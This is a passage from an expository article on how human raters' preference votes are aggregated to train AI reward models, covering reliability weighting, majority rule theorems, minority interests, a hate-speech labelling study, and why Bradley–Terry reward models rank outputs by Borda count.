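| 1 of 3 | 18.9% | Long | Short |
| 0 of 3 | 2.7% | Long | Short |

In the first round, people who like short answers match the majority label 91% of the time and people who like long ones 51%. One vote for a short answer now outweighs two for a long one. When the algorithm scores the raters again, these rates become 99% and 9%. A rater who matches the label only 9% of the time gets a negative weight, so a vote for the long answer counts as strong evidence for the short one. If three raters all choose the long answer, the algorithm now assigns a 99.9% probability that the short answer is better.

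The majority labels gave long answers 22% of the wins, although 30% of raters prefer them. Reliability weighting reduces that share to zero. The algorithm correctly finds that a single taste explains the data if 30% of raters consistently report the opposite of what they see, but it cannot represent the possibility that those raters see the same thing as the others and prefer something different.

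Most datasets mix questions of taste with questions of fact, and a rater's taste can lead the algorithm to discount their accurate judgments of fact. Suppose that half of the pairs have a checkable answer, on which every rater is right 90% of the time, and the other half divide raters by taste as before. If panels are large enough for the majority to be reliable on the facts, a rater from the 30% group agrees with the label on 45% of all pairs. Because this rater prefers long answers, the algorithm gives them a weight of −0.2 on every pair, even though their accuracy on the checkable pairs warrants a weight of +2.2, the same as everyone else's.

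Some methods reverse votes on purpose. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train a reward model together with a trust value α for each rater, and take the chance that the rater prefers A to B to be

$$\sigma\big(\alpha\,(r(A) - r(B))\big)$$

Trust moves towards zero for a rater who votes randomly and becomes negative for one who consistently opposes the scores the model has learned. This can be very useful against sabotage. In simulated robot tasks with three accurate raters and one who always favoured the worse behaviour, a robot trained this way learned to push an object into place about 85% of the time, while two of the three competing methods barely learned the task. An opposed rater can be more useful than a random one, because reversing the opposed rater's votes makes them correct.

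Reversing both the scores and the trust values leaves every predicted vote unchanged, so the votes alone can't show which side is accurate. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust in all raters and no scores, which lets the larger side determine the direction of the scores. In simulations with three accurate raters and one opposed, their method learned the intended scores in all 200 runs. With one accurate rater and three opposed, it never did, and it reversed the accurate rater's votes. In groups of ten raters, the outcome changed almost exactly where the two sides were equal in number.

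A bloc with different values would produce the same votes as these saboteurs. The simulations include no human raters and no questions of value, so they show how the reversal happens but not how often it would happen to real people. Two raters who disagree about length usually agree that a garbled answer is bad, which keeps their scores up. In the same simulations, the method gave less weight to a rater who opposed the others only some of the time, but it did not reverse that rater's votes. Most raters in MultiPref scored between 0.5 and 0.8, so a large bloc that opposes the majority on everything is unlikely there. An average over all pairs could still hide consistent opposition on one topic, such as refusals.

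Before trusting a reliability score, a developer can look for blocs of raters who share values. Members of a bloc agree with one another and dissent on the same topics, while careless raters disagree with one another about as much as with everyone else, and on all kinds of pairs. Estimating reliability separately for each topic limits how much a bloc's dissent on one topic lowers its members' weight on others. Ghiasvand and colleagues do something similar by giving each rater a separate expertise for each task. Separate estimates still don't protect the minority on the topic that divides the raters.

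Agreement among dissenters doesn't explain why they dissent. The minority who knew about Harrisburg, a minority with a shared misconception and a minority with different tastes could all produce the same pattern of votes. Test questions on checkable facts can distinguish the first two. If raters who disagree with the majority about answer length do as well as everyone else on those questions, the developer has no evidence that they are unreliable and has a reason to keep their votes on length at full weight.

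## Matters of value and what a majority can settle

A rater who prefers long answers deserves a full vote on length, but such votes can't show that long answers are correct, however many there are. The jury theorem starts from *p*, a rater's chance of picking the correct answer. If a question of preference has no correct answer, *p* is undefined, and the formulas that turn a vote margin into a probability that the majority is right don't apply.

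More votes still give the developer better information about what people prefer. If 60% of people prefer short answers, a panel of five estimates that share with a standard error of 22 percentage points, and a panel of 1,000 reduces the error to 1.5 points. As the panel grows, the vote settles near 60–40, but it never becomes evidence that the 40% are mistaken. A 900–100 vote shows only that the preference is more widespread than one that wins 600–400.

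### Preference, rightness and the right to decide

Suppose 70 out of 100 people prefer the answer that lists methods of physically disciplining a pet to the answer that rejects the practice. The developer might want to know what this community prefers, what the system should do, or who has the right to decide. A good survey establishes only what the community prefers. What the system should do depends on reasons such as the pain to the animal, which can't take part in the survey. Knowing who has the right to decide doesn't settle what the system should do either, because that person or body may decide badly.

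*Authority, Equality and Democracy*, an essay on political legitimacy, observes that "few things become good or desirable only because most people want them". The default length of an answer is almost such a thing, since a good default is largely one that users like, but majority approval does not by itself make a way of treating animals good.

Even a unanimous preference can be a poor guide to what is good for the people who hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of two men who both prefer to duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Two raters might likewise both approve of a home remedy, one because she thinks it is as strong as the prescribed drug and the other because he thinks it is too weak to do harm. At least one of them is wrong, and learning the facts could change the vote.

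### May's theorem

In 1952 Kenneth May published an argument for majority rule that doesn't depend on there being a correct answer. It applies to a choice between two options, and in it May sets four conditions on the rule that turns votes into a result.

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people exchange votes with one another.
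- Neutrality: if every voter changes sides, the result changes sides too.
- Positive responsiveness: if a voter switches to an option, the switch never hurts that option, and it breaks a tie in the option's favour.

May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. In a panel of five, for example, anonymity means that only the number of votes for each answer matters. Suppose a 3–2 vote for A made B the winner. By neutrality, a 3–2 vote for B would make A the winner. One rater could then switch from B to A and turn a win for A into a win for B, which violates positive responsiveness. If a 3–2 vote for A produced a tie instead, neutrality means a 3–2 vote for B would too, but positive responsiveness requires the same switch to break the tie in A's favor. So A must win when it leads 3–2, and by positive responsiveness it must also win with more votes.

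Developers often break these conditions, sometimes for good reasons. Reliability weights break anonymity. A rule that refuses a request unless two thirds of raters favour complying breaks neutrality, because it makes refusal the default. A rule that keeps only the pairs on which four out of five raters agree breaks positive responsiveness, because a change in the vote from 2–3 to 3–2 still produces no winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a default can be justified, as when a court presumes a defendant innocent. A developer could similarly defend a presumption against answers that might cause serious injury.

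The theorem takes the voters as given, but the choice of voters can decide the result. Suppose a system has three million users in one country, where 70% prefer A, and one million in another, where 20% do. A has 57.5% support across all users, but 45% if the two countries count equally. May's conditions don't determine which weighting is right. They also take the two answers as given, although both may be bad. With three or more answers, majority preferences can form a cycle.

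Some rules that treat people equally in a looser sense also fail May's test. Suppose nine raters are split into three groups of three, and the answer that wins the most groups wins overall. Answer A can win with four of the nine votes if it carries two groups 2–1 and loses the third 0–3. Exchanging votes between groups can change the result, so the rule breaks anonymity, yet no rater has a better position than any other. *Equitable Voting Rules* proposes a weaker standard that accepts such rules. For any two voters, there must be some rearrangement of the whole electorate that puts one in the other's place and never changes the result, however people vote.

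Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, describes a lottery in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome. In a community that divides 60–40, the minority's choice has a 40% chance of winning. Every voter has the same chance of deciding, so a commitment to equality doesn't by itself require majority rule.

### How much people care

Majority rule, the subject of May's theorem, counts a mild preference and a strong one equally. Suppose 60 people prefer answer A by one unit of benefit each, and 40 prefer answer B by three units each. Majority rule picks A, but B has the greater total benefit, because choosing A over B gives A's supporters 60 more units in total and B's supporters 120 fewer.

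If a minority makes up a share *m* of the population and cares *k* times as much as the majority, its choice has the greater total benefit when

$$m\,k > 1 - m$$

For a minority's total strength of preference to exceed the majority's, a minority of 40% has to care more than 1.5 times as much on average, a minority of 20% more than four times as much, and a minority of 5% more than 19 times as much.

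The Rae–Taylor theorem, a defence of majority rule, assumes that everyone gains one unit from getting their way and is equally likely to favour either option. Under these assumptions, majority rule gives everyone the highest expected benefit. In 2010 Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey generalised the result to people with unequal stakes. Total benefit is then highest when each person's vote counts in proportion to their stake. In the example, this gives B 120 votes to A's 60.

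Pairwise comparisons don't record how much each rater has at stake. The vote would still be 60–40 if B's supporters cared 30 times as much as A's, and a Bradley–Terry model would still put A 0.41 points ahead. Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer doesn't reliably measure stakes either, because a rater may be sure that one necklace answer is much better and have nothing to lose if the user gets the other.

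Maximising total benefit can also impose large losses on a few people. Another principle gives priority to the people a decision would harm most. The table compares the three principles. Each person's loss is how strongly they prefer the other answer.

| People who prefer A | People who prefer B | Majority rule | Greatest total benefit | Smallest worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, by 1 unit each | 40, by 3 units each | A | B | B |
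| 95, by 1 unit each | 5, by 10 units each | A | A | B |
| 1,000,000, by 1 unit each | 1, by 1.1 units | A | A | B |

The second row shows the appeal of priority. Choosing A spares 95 people a small loss, but nobody experiences the total of those losses, while five people bear a loss ten times as large. But in the third row, priority lets one person's slightly larger loss outweigh the losses of a million others. A compromise is to count large losses more than proportionally. If the developer squares each loss before adding them, the total in the second row is 500 under A and 95 under B, so B wins. A wins easily in the third row.

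Giving priority to the people with the most to lose from a decision is different from giving priority to those who are worst off in life overall. For example, a poor user may care little about how a chatbot discusses religion, while a rich user may care a great deal. The welfare version of John Rawls's maximin principle requires priority for the worst off, and max-min training applies a related idea to groups of raters.

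Both principles can let people interfere in matters that are not their business. If 1,000 people would each be slightly annoyed to know that someone is reading a frank answer about sex, their combined annoyance could outweigh the reader's benefit. Amartya Sen argued that each person's own preference should decide matters within their private sphere, though he also proved that such rights can conflict with following unanimous preferences. The necklace question falls largely within that sphere, because the answer's length mainly affects the person who asked.

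### Comparing strength between people

The total in the intensity example is meaningful only if a unit of benefit is the same for everyone. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". Multiplying all of one person's utilities by three changes none of that person's choices, so an analyst can't infer the size of the unit from choices. If the analyst recorded the preferences of B's supporters as one unit each instead of three, the figures would still fit their votes, but total benefit would favour A by 60 to 40.

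Ratings from 0 to 100 don't reliably show which raters have stronger preferences, because one rater may use the whole scale and another only the range from 40 to 60. A developer could stretch everyone's ratings to the same range, but this assumes that everyone's strongest preference matters equally, so it would hide a real difference if some people have more at stake. If raters learn that strong preferences count for more, they also have a reason to exaggerate.

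People often agree about who cares more, but Narens and Luce (1983) describe mechanisms that would lead two people to agree completely on this without any true comparison of their utilities. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, argues that even very good evidence about people leaves such comparisons open, but thinks we can settle them without being arbitrary if we first make a value judgement that certain states matter morally. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, was more optimistic. He treated social welfare as a weighted sum of individual utilities and argued that how objective the weights are depends on how much we know about the people concerned.

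According to Sen, a voting rule can work with rankings alone, but a planner who wants to judge which outcome is better for people may need to compare their gains and losses. Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, defends such comparisons in the theory of voting as well. A developer who claims to be maximising benefit to users is acting as a planner and has to make these comparisons.

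Rough comparisons are often enough. In the example, B has the greater total benefit if its supporters care more than 1.5 times as much, so the developer doesn't need to show that the ratio is exactly three. Comparing concrete effects also helps. Most people would agree that following a dangerous instruction and ending up in hospital is more than 1.5 times as bad as reading an unwanted warning. They would find it much harder to compare one person's offence at a joke with another's annoyance at a refusal.

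### Equal treatment and persistent minorities

Many people defend majority rule on grounds other than its benefits. Peter Singer, in an argument summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, says that anyone who insists on getting their own way in a shared matter is in effect claiming to be a dictator, and that equal votes are a fair compromise between these claims. Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, argues that democracy matters because it is part of a society in which people relate to one another as equals. Part of his case is that political decisions involve force, and people with more power to use force on others have a higher status.

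Someone who wants to maximize total benefit can reply that equal votes give too little weight to a person with three times as much to lose. Egalitarians answer that people also disagree about who has more to lose, so whoever sets the weights gains power over everyone else. This objection is serious when a company sets the weights privately, but weaker when both sides can easily see that the stakes differ.

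Kolodny's argument gives a developer little reason to follow a panel of raters. He denies that democracy is justified by giving people what they want, so satisfying 60% of a panel doesn't achieve what he values. That would require the people subject to a decision to have equal influence over it, and a vote among hired raters gives most of them none. A chatbot's answers also don't coerce anyone as laws do, although a company that controls what a widely used chatbot will discuss has some power over what people read.

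Equal votes may not be enough when the same people lose every time. Suppose 100 people vote on 1,000 pairs and split 60–40 on each one. If the sides form at random each time, nearly everyone wins between 570 and 630 votes. If the same 40 people always oppose the same 60, those 40 win none. Both cases produce 40,000 losing votes, but the Rae–Taylor theorem covers only the random case, because it assumes that each person is equally likely to prefer either option.

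Arash Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) that majority rule can violate political equality when some people's social position places them in a persistent majority. In his view, these people have more power because others tend to vote with them, so institutions that limit majorities, such as federalism, can make a society more equal.

In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, Ingham and Kolodny (2023) agree that persistent minorities have a complaint but reject this explanation of it. They imagine 2,000,001 white voters who always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters who always vote against it. No single voter can change the result. Abizadeh's measure of power also gives partial credit for voting on the winning side, but a black voter who switched sides would get almost the same credit as a white voter. The white voter has more power only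 if we suppose the other white voters would have changed their votes with him.

Ingham and Kolodny compare this reasoning to crediting a man with power over the weather because he prays for rain only when the forecast predicts it. They suggest three other explanations for the minority's complaint: its members never get what they want, the resulting policies oppress them, or the white majority has more power as a group than the black minority.

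For AI outputs, the policies that result from the votes seem to matter most. People who like long answers may lose every vote on length and have only a slight complaint. A group whose ordinary speech the system always treats as offensive has a serious complaint, even though it loses no more often. A developer therefore has to find out what a persistent minority loses as well as how often it loses.

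### If moral questions have correct answers

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a vote on a moral question could be evidence of the correct answer, just as it is on a factual one. Novak (2014), in *Majority Rule*, objects that the jury theorem can't cover moral decisions because factual rightness and falseness aren't relevant to them. A realist rejects that premise, and the theorem's mathematics applies to any question with one correct and one incorrect answer.

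Raters would then have to vote for the answer they believe is correct, as the theorem assumes, but developers usually ask them which output they prefer. A rater may enjoy a cruel joke and also think that the system shouldn't tell it. Only the judgement about what the system should do is evidence of what is right.

Raters would also need a better than even chance of being right, and no answer key exists to test this. A developer could test raters on moral questions that almost everyone now regards as settled, such as whether slavery is wrong. But choosing those questions takes moral judgement, and raters who get them right may do no better than chance on contested ones. The developer could also check whether raters know the relevant facts, and whether they judge an act the same way when the people involved swap roles. Passing these checks would make it more plausible that the raters are competent,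 but would not prove it.

Independence is just as hard to achieve, because people learn moral views from families, religions and political movements. Suppose 999 raters belong in equal numbers to three moral traditions, and everyone votes as their tradition teaches. If each tradition is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time, whereas the majority of 999 independent raters with the same accuracy would almost never be wrong. A realist should therefore give more weight to agreement between people with different upbringings than to a lopsided vote among people with the same upbringing.

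Some critics think the argument from the jury theorem proves too much. If 10,000 independent voters each have a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, so by this argument the minority ought to change its mind after every vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a demand for obedience of thought as well as action. A realist can answer that real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions, so dissenters can reasonably keep their views. But that reply also makes the vote weaker evidence, and developers can't use the theorem to dismiss a moral minority unless their raters meet its conditions.

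### What the people affected may know

People targeted by an insult may recognise a coded term that others miss, or know what tends to follow when someone uses it. The philosopher John Dewey made a similar point about government, arguing that even if experts know how to solve a problem, they need the public to tell them where the problems are.

Majority voting can easily lose this knowledge. A small panel often includes nobody from the affected group, and on a panel of three, a single member of that group is outvoted 2–1 if the other two raters miss the insult. In 2023, Eve Fleisig and colleagues found that modelling the targeted group's ratings recovered information that was lost in majority labels.

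A higher harm rating from an affected person doesn't always come from better knowledge. Two people may understand a remark equally well and still disagree about what counts as harmful. Members of a group also disagree with one another, and their knowledge may lead them to see less harm, as when they recognise a slur that the group has reclaimed. Others can check a claim that a word is a slur in some community, or that a kind of message tends to precede threats. If the claim proves correct, it counts as evidence even when only one rater made it.

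Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied disagreement of this kind in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. In the test set they disagreed on 950 posts, and 405 of these (42.6%) received only hateful or offensive labels. They disagreed most often on posts that the majority called offensive (67.9%), followed by those it called hateful (50.5%) and normal (35.5%).

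The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model widely used to classify text. They trained one on majority labels and one on soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and the researchers averaged these outputs to get its prediction.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
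| Accuracy where raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on splits between hateful and offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on those splits | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that training methods can't recover the information that majority labels discard, and that developers should change how they collect the labels. The results on confidence support part of this conclusion, because the model trained on majority labels had much higher confidence in its wrong answers than the model with separate outputs did.

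The accuracy figures are weaker evidence, because accuracy here means agreement with the majority label. On a 2–1 vote, a randomly chosen rater matches the majority only 67% of the time, so some fall in accuracy is unavoidable. A model also gets no credit if it correctly predicts a 2–1 split but rates the minority's label as slightly more likely. Averaging the separate outputs counts every rater equally again, and the researchers acknowledge that this can obscure minority views.

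The concentration of disagreement is also less striking than the paper suggests. If two-way splits fell evenly across the three possible pairs of labels, a third of them would be between hateful and offensive. The researchers report a highly significant statistical test, but it compares rates of disagreement across the three labels and doesn't test the 42.6% figure. "Offensive" is also the middle category, so a careless rater can miss it in either direction. (The label counts add up to 1,924 posts, although the paper gives the size of the test set as 1,892.)

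To check whether raters had misread the posts, the researchers compared the words raters highlighted to justify their labels. In 73.1% of cases where one rater chose hateful and another chose offensive, the words both highlighted made up at least 30% of all the words either highlighted. Average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is reasonable evidence that most raters were reading the same words. It doesn't show that they had different values, because a rater can highlight the right words and then choose between two vague labels almost at random.

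Three votes can't distinguish these explanations. Two thirds of people might always call a post hateful while the rest always call it offensive, or everyone might consider it hateful but pick the wrong label a third of the time. Either way, a panel of three splits 2–1 in favour of "hateful" 44% of the time. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and the dataset has no demographic information to link dissent to any community. So the study doesn't establish the claim in its title that the outvoted raters hold minority values.

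The dataset identifies raters, so researchers could check whether those who call more borderline posts hateful in one half of their work also do so in the other half. If they do, random slips are a less likely explanation for the disagreement.

Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the labels with a scale of harm, for example from 1 to 5, and recruiting raters from the communities that the posts target. A scale would show more clearly how far apart raters are, but somebody would still have to decide which score justifies removing a post. Recruiting from targeted communities exposes raters to abuse directed at their own communities. The researchers call for fair pay, voluntary participation, content warnings and mental health support. They also warn against assuming that any one member speaks for a community.

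### Who may decide

Paid raters, like the respondents to an opinion poll, can show what the public thinks without having any right to decide for it. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) argues that even the power of elected officials is hard to justify on grounds of equality, because they rule largely as they see fit between elections. The case for raters is weaker still, because they don't face elections at all. *Five to Four* (2014) lists three usual defences of majority decisions, which are efficiency, finding the best answer and respect for political equality, and doubts that they carry over to courts such as the US Supreme Court. Efficiency clearly applies to a panel of raters, but political equality doesn't, because equal votes within the panel give no say to the people outside it.

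Decision-makers can be chosen democratically without an election. Novak points out that the ancient Greeks regarded selection by lot as the democratic method. A random panel could claim similar standing if everyone affected had an equal chance of serving, and on Coyne's authority model the company would also have to bind itself to the result. Crowdworkers, by contrast, come from the people who signed up to a platform and accepted the pay.

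Unless a panel or a public body has such authority, the designers remain responsible for the decision. They choose the raters, the two answers, the wording of the question and the rule for counting votes. If both answers to the question about pets are bad, raters can't vote for a third. Designers can also see how a policy works across thousands of prompts. The public can hold a named company to account more easily than a changing group of anonymous contractors.

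The case against leaving value questions to designers resembles the case against rule by experts. Any test of expertise tends to select people from similar backgrounds, whose shared biases may lead them to neglect everyone else's interests. Technical skill is also no sign of good moral judgement. These are good reasons for designers to collect votes from a wide range of people, explain their decisions publicly and accept outside review. But replacing the designers' judgement with a 3–2 vote among contractors would give most of the public no more say than before.

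Some decisions shouldn't depend on a vote. *When Should the Majority Rule?* separates safeguards for individual rights, such as the US Bill of Rights, from rules that protect the interests of outvoted legislators, such as the filibuster in the US Senate. A developer can make a similar distinction. Refusing to reveal a private person's home address protects that person's rights, even if 90% of raters find an answer that reveals it more helpful. Letting 10% of raters veto an informal tone would protect only a preference and would need a separate justification.

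## What the reward model and the trained policy do with a split vote

A developer who trains a single Bradley–Terry model on all raters' votes is using a voting rule, even if nobody deliberately chose one. The fitted scores estimate a shared standard of quality if raters have one and differ only through random error. If raters want different things, the scores are a compromise between them, and the loss function determines which compromise. The policy is then trained to maximise those scores, sometimes until it almost never produces the outputs that the minority preferred.

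### How pooled votes become a Borda count

Suppose several outputs answer the same prompt, raters compare every pair equally often, and each output can receive any score. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of votes that output *y* gets against output *z*. The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest where its slope with respect to every score is zero. For the score of output *y*, this means

$$\sum_{z \neq y}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big] = 0$$

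The first term in the brackets is the share of votes that the model predicts for *y* against *z*, and the second is the share that *y* received. The model's predictions can therefore be wrong for individual pairs, but they must match each output's average share of votes against all the others, which is the output's Borda count.

The scores rank outputs by Borda count. Let $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$, where the sum includes *y* itself. At $t = r(y)$, the term for *y* is σ(0), or one half, so $f(r(y))$ equals one half plus the total of *y*'s vote shares. Because *f* is the same for every output and increases with *t*, an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

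Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this result for votes from people with different preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation behind it, which predates the name "Bradley–Terry", to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. If one output wins every vote, no finite score satisfies the equation, because σ never reaches 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite without changing the ranking.

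### A majority favourite with the second-highest score

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a split vote in which the majority's first choice doesn't get the highest score. Two of five raters rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue beats red 3–2 and green 3–2, while red beats green 5–0. Adding up the votes from all the comparisons gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest score.

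Three of the five raters rank blue first, so blue is the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. The fitted scores correspond to strengths ($e^r$) of about 4.7 for red, 3.5 for blue and 1 for green. The predicted chance that one colour beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

| Comparison | Raters' votes | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
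| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |

Red's average is 70% in both columns, as the equation requires. But no set of scores can reproduce all three votes. If blue scores above red and red scores far above green, blue should beat green by an even larger margin, yet only 60% of raters prefer blue to green. The best fit spreads the error over the three pairs and reverses the majority's preference in one of them.

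Green comes last, but its presence decides the winner. If the raters compared only red and blue, the model would score blue 0.41 points above red. Adding green puts red 0.31 points above blue, although no rater's preference between red and blue has changed. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this as a serious defect because they think a majority's favourite should win and an option that nobody ranks first shouldn't affect the result.

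One defence of the Borda count is that red is acceptable to more people, because blue's supporters all rank red second while red's supporters rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability over narrower majorities, and note the usual criticism that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. Red may be the better compromise if blue's supporters would barely notice a switch to red while red's supporters dislike blue intensely, but the votes don't record how strongly people feel.

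Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also rewards strategic voting. If blue's three supporters falsely vote for green over red, red's total falls to 4, green's rises to 5, and blue wins with 6. Raters rarely know enough about the other votes to plan this, but an organised group with a strong interest in the outcome might.

### When the majority prefers each option to the next

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose that, from best to worst, Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Red beats blue 2–1, blue beats green 2–1, and green beats red 2–1. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

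A reward model can't represent a cycle, because the score differences around any loop of outputs must add up to zero. Predicting all three of these votes correctly would require each difference to be log 2, or 0.69, for a total of 2.08. The best fit gives every colour the same score and predicts 50% for each comparison, when the true figure is 67%. It would give the same scores if everyone were indifferent between the three colours, so the disagreement can't be recovered from the scores.

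Two answers to a prompt can't form a cycle on their own. Cycles can arise when raters compare three or more answers to the same prompt, or when the reward model generalises across prompts with similar answers. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that InstructGPT's rankings of several outputs made cycles possible.

### Which pairs raters compare

An output's Borda count depends on which outputs it is compared with. If both outputs in each pair come from the same pool, comparisons with an output count in proportion to its frequency in that pool. In the five-rater example, red's win rate against green is 40 percentage points higher than blue's, while blue's win rate against the rest of the pool is 10 points higher than red's (counting a comparison between identical outputs as half a win). Red therefore scores higher than blue if green makes up more than a fifth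 of the pool, and lower if green makes up less.

Suppose a language model produces nine answers to a prompt, of which four amount to red, four to blue and one to green. Blue gets the highest score. If the model then produces three slight rewordings of the green answer, green's share rises from 11% to 33% and red overtakes blue. Collecting more votes on the same answers wouldn't correct this, because the result depends on what the language model wrote.

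Language models often produce many versions of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia and others, which weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. Near-duplicates then share a weight instead of each adding a full one. The developer still has to choose a measure of similarity, and two answers that differ by one word, such as "not", may be close on one measure and far apart on another.

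*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this kind of reversal is possible in real opinion data. The researchers took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much different groups liked each answer option, and calculated Borda counts for different mixtures of competing options. Changing the mixture could alter the ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136 (9%). For half of the 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the comparisons from some options to others was enough to change the ranking.

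One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". When each option was compared equally often with each of the others, the third option had the highest Borda count, although it was only the second or third preference of each political group. A different mix of comparisons changed the winner. These figures depend on a model of how survey answers reflect preferences, and a survey's answer options aren't AI outputs. The figures also imply that 80% of the rankings stayed the same whatever the mix.

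### What the reward model can represent

The Borda result assumes that every output can have its own score. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so changing one output's score also changes the scores of others. This lets the model score answers that no rater has seen, but it can also produce mistakes that no voting rule would produce.

Suppose a reward model scores each answer as a constant times its word count. Raters compare answers of 100, 110 and 300 words. Ninety per cent prefer the 300-word answer to each of the others, and everyone prefers the 100-word answer to the 110-word one because the extra ten words contain an error. The best fit is about one point per 100 words, so the model scores the 110-word answer 0.1 points above the 100-word one, even though every rater preferred the shorter answer. The two comparisons with the 300-word answer largely determine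 the constant because their differences in length are much larger.

Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that any linear reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, or a wide class of similar losses, can fail like this. Large reward models use far richer features than a word count, so they are unlikely to make such a simple error. But they score an enormous range of answers with the same parameters, so a pattern across many other pairs can still outweigh a unanimous vote on one pair.

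Richer features don't remove the conflict between raters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides the reward model's avoidable loss into a part caused by features that treat different outputs as the same and a part caused by disagreements that no single set of scores can represent. For example, when preferences among red, green and blue form a cycle with equal margins, a feature that can't distinguish red from green hides the cycle, because blue loses to one and beats the other by the same margin. A feature that distinguishes all three colours exposes the cycle, but the model still predicts 50% for every comparison. The richer feature therefore moves the loss from the first part to the second without reducing it.

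Dong and colleagues conclude that a reward model can have too many features as well as too few. They report that an intermediate number often gave the lowest loss in experiments on three preference datasets. Their formula alone doesn't establish this. With unlimited data and no restriction on how the model uses its features, adding features can't raise the lowest possible loss, because the model could leave them unused. If an intermediate number does best, the cause must be limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scores.

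### Counting victories instead of votes

Xiao and colleagues make the reward model favour the Condorcet winner by replacing the votes on each pair with a majority label and then fitting the Bradley–Terry model as before. Every comparison is now a complete win or loss, so an output's Borda count becomes the share of opponents it beats, which is how the Copeland rule scores it. In the five-rater example, blue beats two opponents, red beats one and green beats none, so blue gets the highest score.

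Like any use of majority labels, this discards the margins. It also doesn't resolve the cycle, because each colour beats one opponent, so the three still tie.

Xiao and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite the problems with the Borda count. Most projects collect one vote per pair, so each pair in the data has a unanimous winner. If one output wins all its recorded comparisons, the reward model will give it the highest score.

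But that output may not be the one that most people prefer. Suppose a developer picks one of the five raters at random for each pair of colours. Blue wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and red wins both of its 40% of the time. In the other 24% of cases, the three votes form a cycle. Xiao and colleagues' result holds for the recorded votes, but blue, the majority's favourite, comes first in the data less often than red. If the developer collects single votes on many similar prompts and the reward model averages over them, the result is again a Borda count.

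### Why votes don't reveal average benefit

A developer might want the output with the greatest average benefit instead of the one that wins most comparisons. Votes alone can't generally identify that output, however many there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations. In both, everyone gets zero benefit from output A. In the first population, output B gives half the people a benefit of 3 and the other half −1, for an average of 1. In the second, it gives half the people 1 and the other half −3, for an average of −1. Both populations vote 50–50, so no method that uses only the votes can choose correctly for both.

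They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to score this information low, which slightly improves the answers for most users but deprives a minority of advice that could decide whether they can afford college. The majority's preference prevails, as in the case of 60 people with mild preferences and 40 with strong ones.

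A rule that always followed the majority could achieve a higher average benefit than the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case where output A gives 60% of people a benefit of 10 and the rest nothing, output B gives 90% a benefit of 3 and the rest 1, and output C gives everyone 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the output with the higher average. But A wins an average of 60% of the votes in its two comparisons and B wins 65%, so the reward model, which follows the Borda count, scores B higher than A.

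The Borda count and average benefit usually produce the same ranking if people's benefits vary randomly around each output's average and the variation follows the same pattern for every output. These conditions may fit small differences in taste, but they fit poorly when a grant matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to everyone else.

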